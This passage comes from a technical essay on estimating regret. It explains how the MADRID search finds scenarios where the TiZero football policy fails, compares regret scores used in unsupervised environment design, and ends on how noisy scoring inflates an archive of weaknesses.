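The first term is the *cross-play value*, what the reference earns against the target from that starting position. The second is the *self-play value*, what the target earns from the same seat against a copy of itself. The opponent and starting position are the same in both terms, so the score is the change in the result when the reference replaces the target on one side. The score estimates regret on the scenario by using the reference in place of the optimal policy, as Samvelyan acknowledges.

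Each episode lasts at most 128 steps, about 13 seconds of play, and ends early if either team scores. It is worth 1 if the team in the first seat scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The simulation is random, so the same shot can go in once and miss the next time. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore average four episodes for each pairing. If the reference scores in three of its four episodes and the fourth is goalless, its cross-play value is 0.75. If the target scores once against a copy of itself, concedes once and draws twice, its self-play value is 0 and the scenario scores 0.75.

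Regret differs from a plain count of failures because of the subtraction. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for environments in which robot-control models fail and scores each one by its failure rate. This method needs no second policy, but it gives the top score to environments in which no robot could succeed.

### Why this is one player's incentive to deviate

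Treat the scenario as a game of its own, which starts at $\theta$ and has the target policy in both seats. The payoffs are $u_1^\theta = V^\theta$ for the first seat and $u_2^\theta = -V^\theta$ for the second. If the reference is a best response $b$ to the target, the score becomes

$$V^\theta(b, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) = u_1^\theta(b, \pi_T) - u_1^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) = \delta_1^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

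This is the first player's incentive to deviate, the same quantity that *OpenSpiel* adds up over players to get NashConv.

The second player's incentive is also a regret, but on a different scenario. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mirror image of $\theta$, in which the two teams have exchanged positions. If the rules treat both teams alike, then $V^{\bar\theta}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = -V^\theta(\pi_B, \pi_A)$. Writing $b'$ for the best response from the second seat, we get

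$$\delta_2^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) = -V^\theta(\pi_T, b') + V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) = V^{\bar\theta}(b', \pi_T) - V^{\bar\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

The right-hand side is the target's regret on $\bar\theta$. Adding the two incentives gives the NashConv of the game that starts at $\theta$. The self-play terms cancel because they have opposite signs:

$$\text{NashConv}^\theta = \text{Regret}^\theta + \text{Regret}^{\bar\theta} = V^\theta(b, \pi_T) + V^{\bar\theta}(b', \pi_T)$$

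In the earlier example of two attackers facing one defender, the best policy scores in 70% of cases and the target in 20%, so the attacking side's regret is 0.5. If the best possible defence would cut the target's scoring from 20% to 10%, the defending side's regret is −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1. NashConv is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which also equals 0.7 − 0.1, and exploitability is half of that, 0.3.

The same algebra applies to a game that starts from a randomly drawn position. Football players can see where everyone is, so a best response can adapt to each scenario separately, and its overall gain is the average of its gains across scenarios. If every scenario is as likely as its mirror image, the target's exploitability in that game equals its average regret over the scenarios. MADRID searches for the scenarios with the highest regret rather than estimating this average, so the mean score in its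 archive will usually be well above the regret on a typical random scenario.

The relation is looser in a real match, which starts from a kick-off. An opponent can profit from a bad position only by steering play into it, and a scenario that no sequence of play reaches adds nothing to the exploitability of the match. A high-regret scenario proves that the target is exploitable when play starts there, but showing that an opponent could get there takes further evidence.

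Game theorists use "regret" for both ideas. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of algorithms that build up a pool of best responses, uses the word for a player's gain from switching to a best response. In poker, *RSD-Poker* (2026) uses "solver regret" for a narrower quantity, a loss relative to the values of actions in a single state, and distinguishes it from a best-response search against a whole policy. MADRID's score is closer to the best-response search because the reference policy plays the entire episode.

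### How the search works

A scenario in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of 20 outfield players and the ball. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals. Samvelyan and colleagues divide the pitch into 160 equal cells and classify each scenario by the cell that contains the ball, because the ball's position separates attacking from defending situations at both ends of the pitch.

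The archive has one such grid for each of 51 reference policies. These are 48 copies of TiZero saved during its training and the game's built-in easy, medium and hard bots. Each grid has 160 cells, so the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

The search runs MAP-Elites on these grids. It starts from random scenarios that place every player and the ball independently, with lengthwise coordinates between −0.9 and 0.9 and widthwise coordinates between −0.4 and 0.4. To mutate a stored scenario, it shifts every player and the ball by a small amount drawn from a normal distribution. It then scores the new scenario with the reference policy whose grid held the original, and the new scenario competes for a cell in that grid.

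The experiments used CMA-ME, a refined version that learns what directions of change have been improving the archive and draws new scenarios accordingly, instead of making purely random shifts. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about a twentieth of the range of lengthwise positions and an eighth of the range of widthwise positions.

Scoring one scenario takes at most eight episodes, or 1,024 steps, about a third of a match. A MADRID run of 5,000 iterations took around 8.5 days on one graphics card, and the group used three random seeds. ISMCTS-BR needed more than 100 specialised chips per experiment. MADRID needs less compute because it trains nothing. It also assumes nothing about the target's internals, since it only runs the target and records who scores.

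The saving depends on having suitable references. One of TiZero's developers provided the saved copies of it. An outsider without them would have had only the three built-in bots as references.

Samvelyan and colleagues use many references because each may do well in different scenarios. Their method tests each new scenario only with the reference whose grid its parent came from, so a position where TiZero has high regret against one saved copy is not automatically tried with the other 50. Getting the best estimate of regret on a particular scenario would require running all the references on it and taking the highest expected value, just as one would take the highest value from several searches for a best response.

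### What the search found

To see which parts of the method mattered, the group compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random scenarios and kept no archive. Its average score was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than the references on random positions. Averaging scores over random positions would therefore have suggested that TiZero had little to learn from its references, which shows why the search was necessary. The second also drew random scenarios but stored the best ones in an archive. It kept pace with MADRID early on, then fell behind because it could not create new scenarios by mutating the high-scoring ones it had found, which supports the use of mutation.

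That average also doesn't show that regret on random positions is low. A negative score, like LBR's losses to DeepStack, means only that the chosen opponent was not good enough to reveal any weakness.

In the final archives, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero on about 90% of the scenarios. Across all references, the reference scored a goal against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining cases ended without a goal. The 90% is the share of scenarios with positive regret, while the 70% is how often references score, regardless of what TiZero would have done from the same position. A reference that scores in three of four episodes counts in full towards the first figure and as 75% towards the second. Subtracting the second figure from the first therefore doesn't give the share of scenarios in which the reference did better than TiZero without scoring.

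Both figures come from scenarios that the search selected for being bad for TiZero, so neither estimates how often TiZero errs in ordinary play. The search selected them using averages of four episodes, so some probably got into the archive partly by luck.

Regret rose with the rank of the reference. Copies of TiZero from late in training exposed more severe weaknesses than early ones, presumably because the early ones cannot score from the chances that TiZero wastes. The built-in bots did about as well as copies from the middle of training. This is surprising, because many of those copies were probably better players than any of the bots. TiZero had almost caught up with the hard bot by the end of its first stage of training and kept improving for the rest of the 45 days. The bots may have made up for being weaker with a different style of play, which would help in positions that TiZero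 and its copies all handle badly.

The trend with rank has a limit, because a reference identical to the target has the same cross-play and self-play values, and so an expected score of zero on every scenario. A late copy can have a high expected score only where its play differs from the final policy's.

Samvelyan and colleagues found high-regret scenarios all over the pitch, but those with the highest regret tended to have the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The short episodes probably contribute to this, because in 13 seconds a team can easily score from the edge of the penalty area, but an attack that starts at the other end will often run out of time whichever policy is playing.

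### Offsides, own goals and slow opponents

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-scoring scenarios and described eleven types of failure. The list shows that each type occurs, but not how often.

In one type, TiZero passes to a teammate who is clearly offside. A player is offside when they are in the opponent's half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, and passing to them gives the other team a free kick. From the same position, the reference policies kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rule. Lin and colleagues had added flags to TiZero's input that mark teammates who may be offside, so TiZero had the information it needed, but training did not teach it to use that information reliably in these positions.

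TiZero's most striking failure was scoring own goals. In some scenarios its players needlessly shot into their own net, while the reference policy, starting from the same positions, counterattacked and often scored.

TiZero also struggled against opponents who move slowly. Its players always sprint, and when defending they mostly try to block an attacker's path instead of tackling. In one scenario, an attacker controlled by the reference policy walks past three of TiZero's defenders and scores. This may be because TiZero learned to defend mainly against copies of itself, which would also have sprinted, so it had little practice against players who walked. Samvelyan and colleagues warn more generally that policies can overfit to the opponents they met in training.

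Several other failures concern shooting. TiZero shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting when slowing down would have been more accurate, or hesitated until the goalkeeper took the ball. It also failed to pass to teammates in better positions. In matches, TiZero completed far more of its attacks through teamwork than its rivals, averaging 19.2 passes and 1.3 assists against 11.5 and 0.2 for the hard bot. Its passing problem is not apparent from those averages alone.

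The walking attacker exposes a fault in TiZero's defence and the shot from a narrow angle exposes a fault in its attack, but the two can have the same score.

### How a scenario can score 1 or 1.75

A single cross-play episode and a single self-play episode can combine in nine ways, which give the following scores.

| Cross-play result | Target concedes in self-play | No goal in self-play | Target scores in self-play |
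|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No goal | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference concedes | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A score of 1 can arise in two ways. The reference may score a goal against TiZero from a position where TiZero doesn't score against itself. Or the reference may neither score nor concede, while TiZero concedes a goal in self-play from the same seat, perhaps by shooting into its own net.

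The highest possible regret is 2, which requires the reference to score a goal every time and TiZero to concede every time when it plays in the reference's place. One scenario in the archive reached 1.75, with the last of the 48 saved copies as the reference. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the reference scores from this position while TiZero concedes in self-play.

Each term averages four episodes, so it is a multiple of 0.25, and only two combinations give a regret of 1.75. Either the reference policy scored in all four of its episodes and TiZero conceded in three of its four, or the reference policy scored in three and TiZero conceded in all four. In both cases, seven of the eight episodes had the worst possible result for TiZero and the other was goalless.

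That is strong evidence of a real weakness in this position, although its exact size is uncertain because there were only eight episodes and the search picked this scenario out of many. The result also needs explaining, because the reference was the last saved copy and so probably plays much like TiZero. If the score is close to the true value, a small difference between two versions of the same policy determines whether the team scores or concedes from this position.

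### When the score is a lower bound on regret

Samvelyan and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of a lower bound on the true regret. As with any limited search, the best policy earns at least as much as the reference, so using the reference instead can only lower the first term of the formula. If the best policy would earn 0.7 from a position, the reference earns 0.5 and the target earns 0.2 against itself, the score is 0.3 and the regret is 0.5. The reference does not have to be strong in general, because a policy that loses most full matches can still give a useful bound on a scenario that suits it. The self-play term needs no approximation, since the target can play both sides, so the bound is loose only when the reference earns less than the best policy would.

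The bound holds only if the score and the regret refer to the same game. MADRID's episodes last 128 steps and count only goals, so the score bounds regret in that short game. TiZero trained on full matches, and an attack that would score after 200 steps counts for nothing here. TiZero could therefore choose the better plan for a full match and still have positive regret over 13 seconds. This can't explain own goals or passes to offside players, but it might explain some cases where TiZero delays a shot. Lin and colleagues also gave TiZero small extra rewards during training, such as 0.0001 per step for keeping the ball. The possession reward adds up to about 0.013 over a whole episode, compared with 1 for a goal, so it is unlikely to have distorted TiZero's choices much.

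The reference also has to be a policy that the best response could have copied. The 48 saved copies meet this condition because they have the same inputs and actions as TiZero, but the built-in bots may not meet it. Lin and colleagues say that the hard bot controls the game engine directly, and that the strength setting they varied in training gives opposing players more speed and stamina. If a bot's difficulty setting has the same effect on its players, part of its advantage could be physical, and no change in TiZero's decisions would remove that part. The scores against the bots would then bound regret only in a game where every policy could use the bots' powers.

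Even when these conditions hold, the bound applies to expected values, whereas MADRID stores averages of four episodes. Consider a position from which the target, the reference and the best policy would each score a goal half of the time, with no goal otherwise. All three have an expected value of 0.5, so the true regret and the expected score are both zero. The measured score, however, depends on how many goals the target and the reference happen to score in four attempts each. In 93 of 256 cases (36%) it is 0.25 or more, which would wrongly suggest a weakness in the target, and in 37 cases (14%) it is 0.5 or more.

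Each measured score is correct on average, so the errors would roughly cancel over many scenarios chosen in advance, but an individual score can be well above the true regret. In this example its standard error is about 0.35, and reducing that to 0.05 would take 200 episodes of each pairing instead of four. The archive makes the problem worse because a scenario replaces another whenever its measured score is higher, even if the difference is due to chance.

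## Estimating regret without a fixed reference policy

MADRID could compare TiZero with 48 saved copies and three built-in bots because TiZero had already finished training. Researchers who use regret to decide what a policy should practise next rarely have such a collection. Their policy is still learning, its saved copies are mostly weaker than the current version, and often nobody has built a better agent for the task. They therefore have to estimate the best achievable return from what the training run produces.

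Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this kind of training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program called the *teacher* sets them for the policy in training, the *student*. A teacher that chooses at random produces mostly easy mazes. A teacher that minimises the student's return has an incentive to wall off the goal, and the student learns nothing from a maze it cannot solve. A teacher that maximises regret has no such incentive, because even the best policy fails in an impossible maze, so the student's regret there is zero.

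Dennis and colleagues prove that if the teacher and the student reach an equilibrium, the student has a *minimax regret* policy, meaning that no other policy has lower worst-case regret. The proof assumes that the teacher maximises true regret, but in practice it has only an estimate.

### A second agent trained alongside

PAIRED, the method in the same paper, trains a second agent called the *antagonist* on the same scenarios as the student. The teacher's reward is the difference between their returns, so it learns to build scenarios that the antagonist can solve and the student cannot. Each agent plays $K$ episodes on a scenario. If $R^A_k$ and $R^S_k$ are the returns of the antagonist and the student in episode $k$, the score is

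$$\text{score}(\theta) = \max_k R^A_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R^S_k$$

This score is too low whenever the antagonist plays worse than the best policy would. It can also be too high, because it uses the antagonist's best episode instead of its average. This doesn't happen in a deterministic environment, where the same moves from the same start always have the same result, because the best policy must earn at least as much as a policy that repeats the moves of the best episode. When chance affects the result, the best episode may have been lucky. Suppose every policy wins a scenario half the time. The true regret is zero, but the best of four episodes is a win 15 times out of 16, so the score averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44.

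In the original tests, PAIRED trained better students than the alternatives did. On a hand-designed labyrinth, its students reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students whose teacher minimised their return and 0% for students that practised on random mazes.

A more serious error occurs when the antagonist lacks a skill that the environment requires. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested PAIRED on mazes in which a locked door can block the way to the goal, so the agent must first find a key. Few random mazes require the key. An antagonist that has never needed a key fails in those mazes, as does the student, so both returns are zero. The estimated regret is then zero, although a policy that used the key would succeed. The teacher therefore gets no reward for building more such mazes,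 and the students did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

### Scores from the student's own predictions

Other methods don't need a second agent. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes a family of methods with two teachers, one that generates new scenarios and one that stores them and chooses which to replay. In prioritised level replay (PLR), the generator creates scenarios at random, and the student practises mostly on stored scenarios with high scores. A variant called ACCEL also mutates stored scenarios, much as MAP-Elites does.

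These methods usually compute the score from the student's *value function*, a network that learns during training to predict the remaining return. Here $\hat v_t$ is its prediction at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less.

**Positive value loss** (PVL) measures how often and by how much the student does better than predicted. At each step, the surprise is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t$, the difference between the prediction and what the next step revealed. PVL adds up the surprises from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones through a constant $\lambda$, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the episode's $T$ steps:

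$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big)$$

**Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) replaces the best achievable return with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the student has ever obtained on the scenario:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(R_{\max} - \hat v_t\right)$$

A scenario with a single decision shows how the two scores go wrong. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the student succeeds with probability $p$, and the best policy always succeeds. The true regret is then $1-p$. If the value function correctly predicts $p$, the surprise is $1-p$ after a success and $-p$ after a failure. PVL counts only positive surprises, so its average is $p(1-p)$, which is the true regret multiplied by $p$. If the student succeeds 10% of the time, regret is 0.9 but PVL is 0.09, and if the student always fails, regret is 1 but PVL is 0.

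In this example, MaxMC gives the exact regret once the student has succeeded, because $R_{\max}$ is then 1 and the score is $1-p$. Until then, the score is zero or below. A student with a 5% chance of success has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts, so MaxMC will probably miss a regret of 0.95. Mead and colleagues add that MaxMC is usable only when the reward comes at the end of the episode, because $R_{\max}$ is the return from the whole episode and $\hat v_t$ estimates only the return that remains.

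PVL and MaxMC both depend on accurate value predictions. If the student always solves a scenario but the value function predicts 0.6, both scores are 0.4, although regret is zero.

**Maximised negative advantage** (MNA), which Mead and colleagues introduced, looks for moments when the student was in a good position and then lost it. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and $v_t$ is the true expected return from step $t$ onwards. A policy could repeat the student's moves up to step $t$ and then play as the student usually does. The best policy earns at least as much as this one for every choice of $t$, which gives a lower bound on regret:

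$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_t \Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t v_t\Big) - v_0$$

For example, a student starts a maze with a 60% chance of reaching the goal, turns into a corridor from which it would succeed 80% of the time, and then takes a wrong turn that lowers its chance to 10%. Ignoring the discount, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the maze is solvable, the true regret is 0.4.

Mead and colleagues depart from this bound to account for imperfect predictions. They partly replace $v_0$ with what happened later in the episode, which reduces the bias from a wrong initial prediction but adds noise. In the example, subtracting the final 0.1 from the peak of 0.8 gives 0.7, which is more than the true regret. Such errors average out over many episodes if the predictions are accurate. The final score is the average over all steps of the episode.

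A learned value function may also be too optimistic about an impossible scenario, which would then score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any scenario that the student has never solved. This rule removes impossible scenarios, but it also removes solvable ones in which the student always fails.

| Score | Stand-in for the best return | Too low when | Too high when |
|---|---|---|---|
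| PAIRED | Best episode of a second agent | The second agent fails too | Chance decides episodes |
| PVL | None (counts upward surprises) | The student usually fails | Predictions are too low |
| MaxMC | Student's best return so far | The student has not yet succeeded | Predictions are too low, or chance decides episodes |
| MNA | Best position reached, by the student's predictions | The student has never succeeded | Predictions along the way are too high |

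### What the scores measure in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked PVL and MaxMC against the student's actual success rate. They used JaxNav, which simulates a wheeled robot that has to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles, using distance readings from a laser scanner. They took the best policy from a set of PLR training runs that used MaxMC, ran it on random scenarios, and selected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the policy again on every scenario, with ten parallel simulations of 512 steps each, and compared the average PVL and MaxMC scores with the success rates.

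In scenarios that some policy can always solve, regret is roughly one minus the success rate $p$, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate, and it did not correlate with how much the robot still had to learn, which Rutherford and colleagues measure by $p(1-p)$. PVL did correlate weakly with $p(1-p)$, as the one-decision example would suggest, but it was so noisy that scenarios the robot had already mastered scored as highly as those it solved half the time. The researchers suspect that an inaccurate value function causes these problems, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

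This test involved one policy in one environment, and the correlation between MaxMC and success was slight. Stronger evidence comes from the scenarios that PLR and ACCEL stored during training. Students succeeded in 84% to 97% of their attempts on these scenarios, whichever score was used. The average of $p(1-p)$ was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25, so students must have solved nearly every stored scenario either almost always or almost never.

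Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself was a bad guide for training or whether only its estimates were. They trained students on an oracle score, one minus the measured success rate, using only scenarios they had checked were solvable. These students were among the best in the study. One minus the success rate equals regret only if the best policy always succeeds, which the solvability check ensures. Without the check, the same score did badly because it is 1 for every impossible scenario, and those filled the training set.

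### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose $p(1-p)$ as a training score in its own right and call it *learnability*. The student can learn from a success, which happens with probability $p$, and the room left for improvement is $1-p$, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement. It is also the variance of an outcome scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Learnability is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for scenarios that the student always or never solves, including impossible ones.

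Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), pauses training at regular intervals, runs the student on thousands of random scenarios and keeps those with the highest learnability for the next stretch of training. Estimating a success rate takes many more episodes than computing PVL or MaxMC. The overhead was small in their experiments because a graphics card could simulate up to 25,000 scenarios at once and these episodes required no network updates.

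SFL outperformed PLR and random selection in all four test environments, and ACCEL in the three where ACCEL could run. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL. This supports the researchers' view that the main problem had been the scores rather than the training procedures around them. They also tried a score that is zero for never-solved scenarios and otherwise one minus the success rate, which approximates true regret without a solvability check. This score matched learnability in JaxNav but did worse in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task.

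Mead and colleagues later compared these scores on mazes, mazes that require a key, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the average share of hand-designed test scenarios that students solved after training.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
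| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| SFL (learnability) | 88% | 68% | 2% |

MNA had the best results in both kinds of maze but tied with MaxMC in Sokoban. When ACCEL used the two scores in Sokoban, MaxMC reached 51% and MNA 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be the better choice when a large share of the solvable scenarios are hard. They also trained a generator to maximise each score directly. With PVL or MaxMC, its students did no better than students trained on random scenarios, and usually did worse. A generator that optimises a flawed score can exploit the flaws more thoroughly than a program that only ranks random scenarios.

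### Testing a policy on its own worst scenarios

Researchers usually test the finished student on a handful of hand-designed scenarios. Rutherford and colleagues object that these are arbitrary and say little about the worst case, and they propose the following test instead:

1. Generate 10,000 random scenarios and make sure that all of them are solvable.
2. Run the policy for ten episodes on each one.
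3. Select the $\alpha$% of scenarios with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on the selected scenarios and report its average success rate in the new episodes only.

The average over the worst $\alpha$% is known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. Each policy faces its own worst scenarios, so a policy cannot score well just because its weaknesses differ from those a test designer anticipated.

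The new episodes in the last step prevent bad luck from looking like weakness. Suppose a policy has a 90% success rate on each of 10,000 scenarios. With ten episodes per scenario, some scenarios will still score low by chance, and the 100 lowest will average about 58%. A researcher who reported that figure would be reporting a weakness that does not exist. In new episodes on the same 100 scenarios, the policy would succeed about 90% of the time.

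A smaller error remains because ten episodes are too few to identify the worst scenarios perfectly, so some of the selected scenarios are not among the worst $\alpha$%. The average success rate of the selected set is therefore at least as high as that of the true worst set, and the test makes a policy look somewhat more robust than it is.

In JaxNav with a single robot, all the training methods had similar success rates over the full set of scenarios, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. In mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL again did better on the worst-case test.

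### When the best return is hard to estimate

The experiments in *No Regrets* do not separate errors in estimating the best return from errors in estimating the student's own return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two scores that differ only in how they estimate the best return. The paper is about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them as if it had the wrong goal. For example, a simulated mouse that almost always finds cheese in the top left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Such a policy has high regret in scenarios where the two goals call for different behaviour, so a teacher that maximises regret should find those scenarios and correct the mistake.

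Both scores subtract the student's average return in its latest episodes from a maximum return. *Max-latest* uses the highest return the student has ever obtained on the scenario, much as MaxMC does. *Oracle-latest* uses the exact maximum, which a program written for each environment computes by solving the scenario.

The two scores gave very different results in an environment called Keys and Chests, where the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training scenarios had 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse needed every key. The rare scenarios that could reveal a wrong goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. With the oracle, ACCEL trained students that behaved correctly at every nonzero share of these rare scenarios tested, down to one in 100,000. With max-latest, ACCEL did worse than training on random scenarios.

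The researchers explain that with so few chests, the student is unlikely to earn a high return by chance, so max-latest underestimates the highest possible return. Suppose each chest is worth 1. In a common scenario, the student has keys for only 3 of the 10 chests. It opens 2 on average and has once opened 3, so the estimated regret and the true regret are both 1. In a rare scenario, the student averages 0.5 and has never opened more than one chest, although the best policy would open all 3. The true regret is 2.5, but the estimate is only 0.5, so the teacher prefers the common scenario.

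Max-latest performed better in the two simpler environments, where the mouse only has to reach a piece of cheese. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL's ability to mutate scenarios seems to have made the problem worse, because it produced more scenarios that the biased score favoured. PLR, which can only replay scenarios from the random generator, was less affected.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Even an exact regret score can be misleading if the policy cannot tell which scenario it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal on the left and the other with it on the right. The agent sees the same thing in both until it has chosen a side. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and choosing the wrong side −1. The best policy for each maze earns 1, but no single policy can earn 1 in both. A policy that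 picks a side at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in each maze. This regret is called *irreducible* because no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

The poker example from the last betting round, where the best response to the opponent's bet is to fold, shows the same effect. Suppose a researcher makes the opponent's hand part of the scenario. Folding then has a regret of 20 big blinds against the weak hand, because calling would win that much, and calling has a regret of 10 against the strong hand. Calling two thirds of the time minimises worst-case regret over the two scenarios, with a regret of 6.7 in each. But three quarters of the opponent's bets come from strong hands, so that policy loses 1.7 big blinds on average each time it faces a bet.

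Irreducible regret can keep a student training on levels where it can no longer improve. In Beukman and colleagues' example, ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret ends up choosing only the T-mazes, whose regret stays higher, and the student never learns to solve the others. They tested this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. The correct lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the teacher decides whether the student can see which lever is correct. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are ten times as large, and random guessing has a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. Students of PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on the hidden version, so they failed even when the answer was visible.

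Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, an algorithm that first trains on the highest-regret scenarios, then sets aside every scenario that the student cannot distinguish from them and repeats this on the rest. Its students always chose the right lever when they could see the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret and that it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because the usual scores estimate regret so imperfectly that irreducible regret affects them less.

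If the outcome of chance is not part of the scenario, even the best policy cannot know it, so exact regret on a coin toss is zero. But the substitute scores stay positive. After one lucky win, MaxMC stays at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 however long the student trains, and learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic environments in which the student either succeeds or fails.

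### From training scenarios to a finished policy

Unlike a teacher, whose student is still learning, someone looking for weaknesses in a finished policy can measure its average return on a scenario directly, as precisely as compute allows, without a value function. This removes the errors that come from bad value predictions. The best achievable return is still unknown, and the results from Keys and Chests suggest that errors in estimating it can be enough to point a search towards the wrong scenarios.

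The policy's own best episode is a poor guide to the best achievable return. Suppose the target policy shoots into its own net every time it starts from a certain position, while another policy would always score from there. MaxMC would be zero because the target's best return equals its average. PVL with accurate predictions, MNA and learnability would also be zero. In training, a low score for such a position makes sense because a student that never succeeds has little to learn from, but in diagnosis it would hide the most serious failures. Learnability would also rank a position where the target succeeds half of the time above one where it always fails, and would give the same score to positions where it fails 1% and 99% of the time.

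A second agent avoids this problem if it can succeed where the target fails. PAIRED's antagonist often cannot, because it learns from the same scenarios at the same time as the student. Once the target has finished training, researchers can train the second agent for longer and on scenarios of their choice, as with the approximate best responses in poker and Go. The solvability check in *No Regrets* is also useful, since a path to the goal found by a program is proof that success is possible, even if no trained agent has managed it.

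The training results in these studies show which scores produced better students, but they are weaker evidence of how well the scores diagnose a policy's weaknesses. A score can improve training by supplying scenarios of suitable difficulty even if it estimates regret badly. For instance, MaxMC outperformed MNA with ACCEL in Sokoban, but this does not show that MaxMC's estimates were closer to the true regret.

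Irreducible regret also affects diagnosis, even with a fixed reference policy. If the target always turns right in the T-mazes and the reference always turns left, the reference scores 2 on the maze with the goal on the left and −2 on the other. A search that keeps high scores would report the first maze as a severe weakness, although neither policy is better. Averaging over all the scenarios that the target cannot tell apart gives the correct answer of zero, but the researcher has to know which scenarios those are. This matters less in simulated football, where the players can see all the positions.

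Most of these tests involved a single agent, and the robots in JaxNav's multi-robot tests were not opponents. In a game between two sides, an opponent that chooses its moves at random adds more chance to the outcome. If the target scores from some position in half of its games against a copy of itself, and no policy could do better there, its best result in four games will almost always be a goal. MaxMC would then estimate a regret of about 0.5, even though the target cannot improve.

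## How repeated noisy scoring inflates an archive of weaknesses

A search for weaknesses measures many scenarios and keeps those with the highest scores. Each measurement includes some luck, so the scenarios the search keeps tend to be those whose scores were raised by luck. In the football archive of Samvelyan and colleagues, each score averages only four episodes of each pairing, and each cell keeps the highest score that any scenario in it has received.

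### Why the highest recorded score is usually too high

Let $\mu_i$ be the true expected score of scenario $i$ and $X_i$ its measured score, and suppose that each measurement is correct on average, so that $E[X_i] = \mu_i$. If the search keeps the scenario $i^*$ with the highest measurement, then

$$E[X_{i^*}] = E\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest measurement is at least as high as the measurement of the truly best scenario, which is right on average. The second holds because the scenario the search keeps cannot have a higher true score than the best one. The recorded score of the kept scenario is therefore too high on average whenever noise can change which scenario the search keeps. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

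In the earlier example, the target and the reference each score half the time from the same position, so the true regret is zero. With four episodes each, there are 256 equally likely combinations of results. In one of them, the reference always scores and the target never does, which gives a measured score of 1. In eight others, the measured score is 0.75, because either the reference misses once and the target never scores, or the reference always scores and the target scores once. A single measurement therefore reaches 0.75 or more with probability 9/256, or 3.5%.

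If $n$ such scenarios compete for the same cell one after another, each with its own episodes, the chance that they all stay below 0.75 is $(247/256)^n$.

| Scenarios tried in the cell | Chance that the stored score is at least 0.75 | Chance that it is 1 | Average stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 4% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 97% | 32% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.995 |

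None of these scenarios exposes a weakness, but the stored score climbs towards 1 as the search goes on. A rising average score in an archive is therefore weak evidence that the search is finding worse failures. *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) points out that an algorithm which always keeps the best result will overestimate scores more and more over time. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a lucky solution holds a cell, only a luckier one can replace it.

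### Why the search favours chance-driven scenarios

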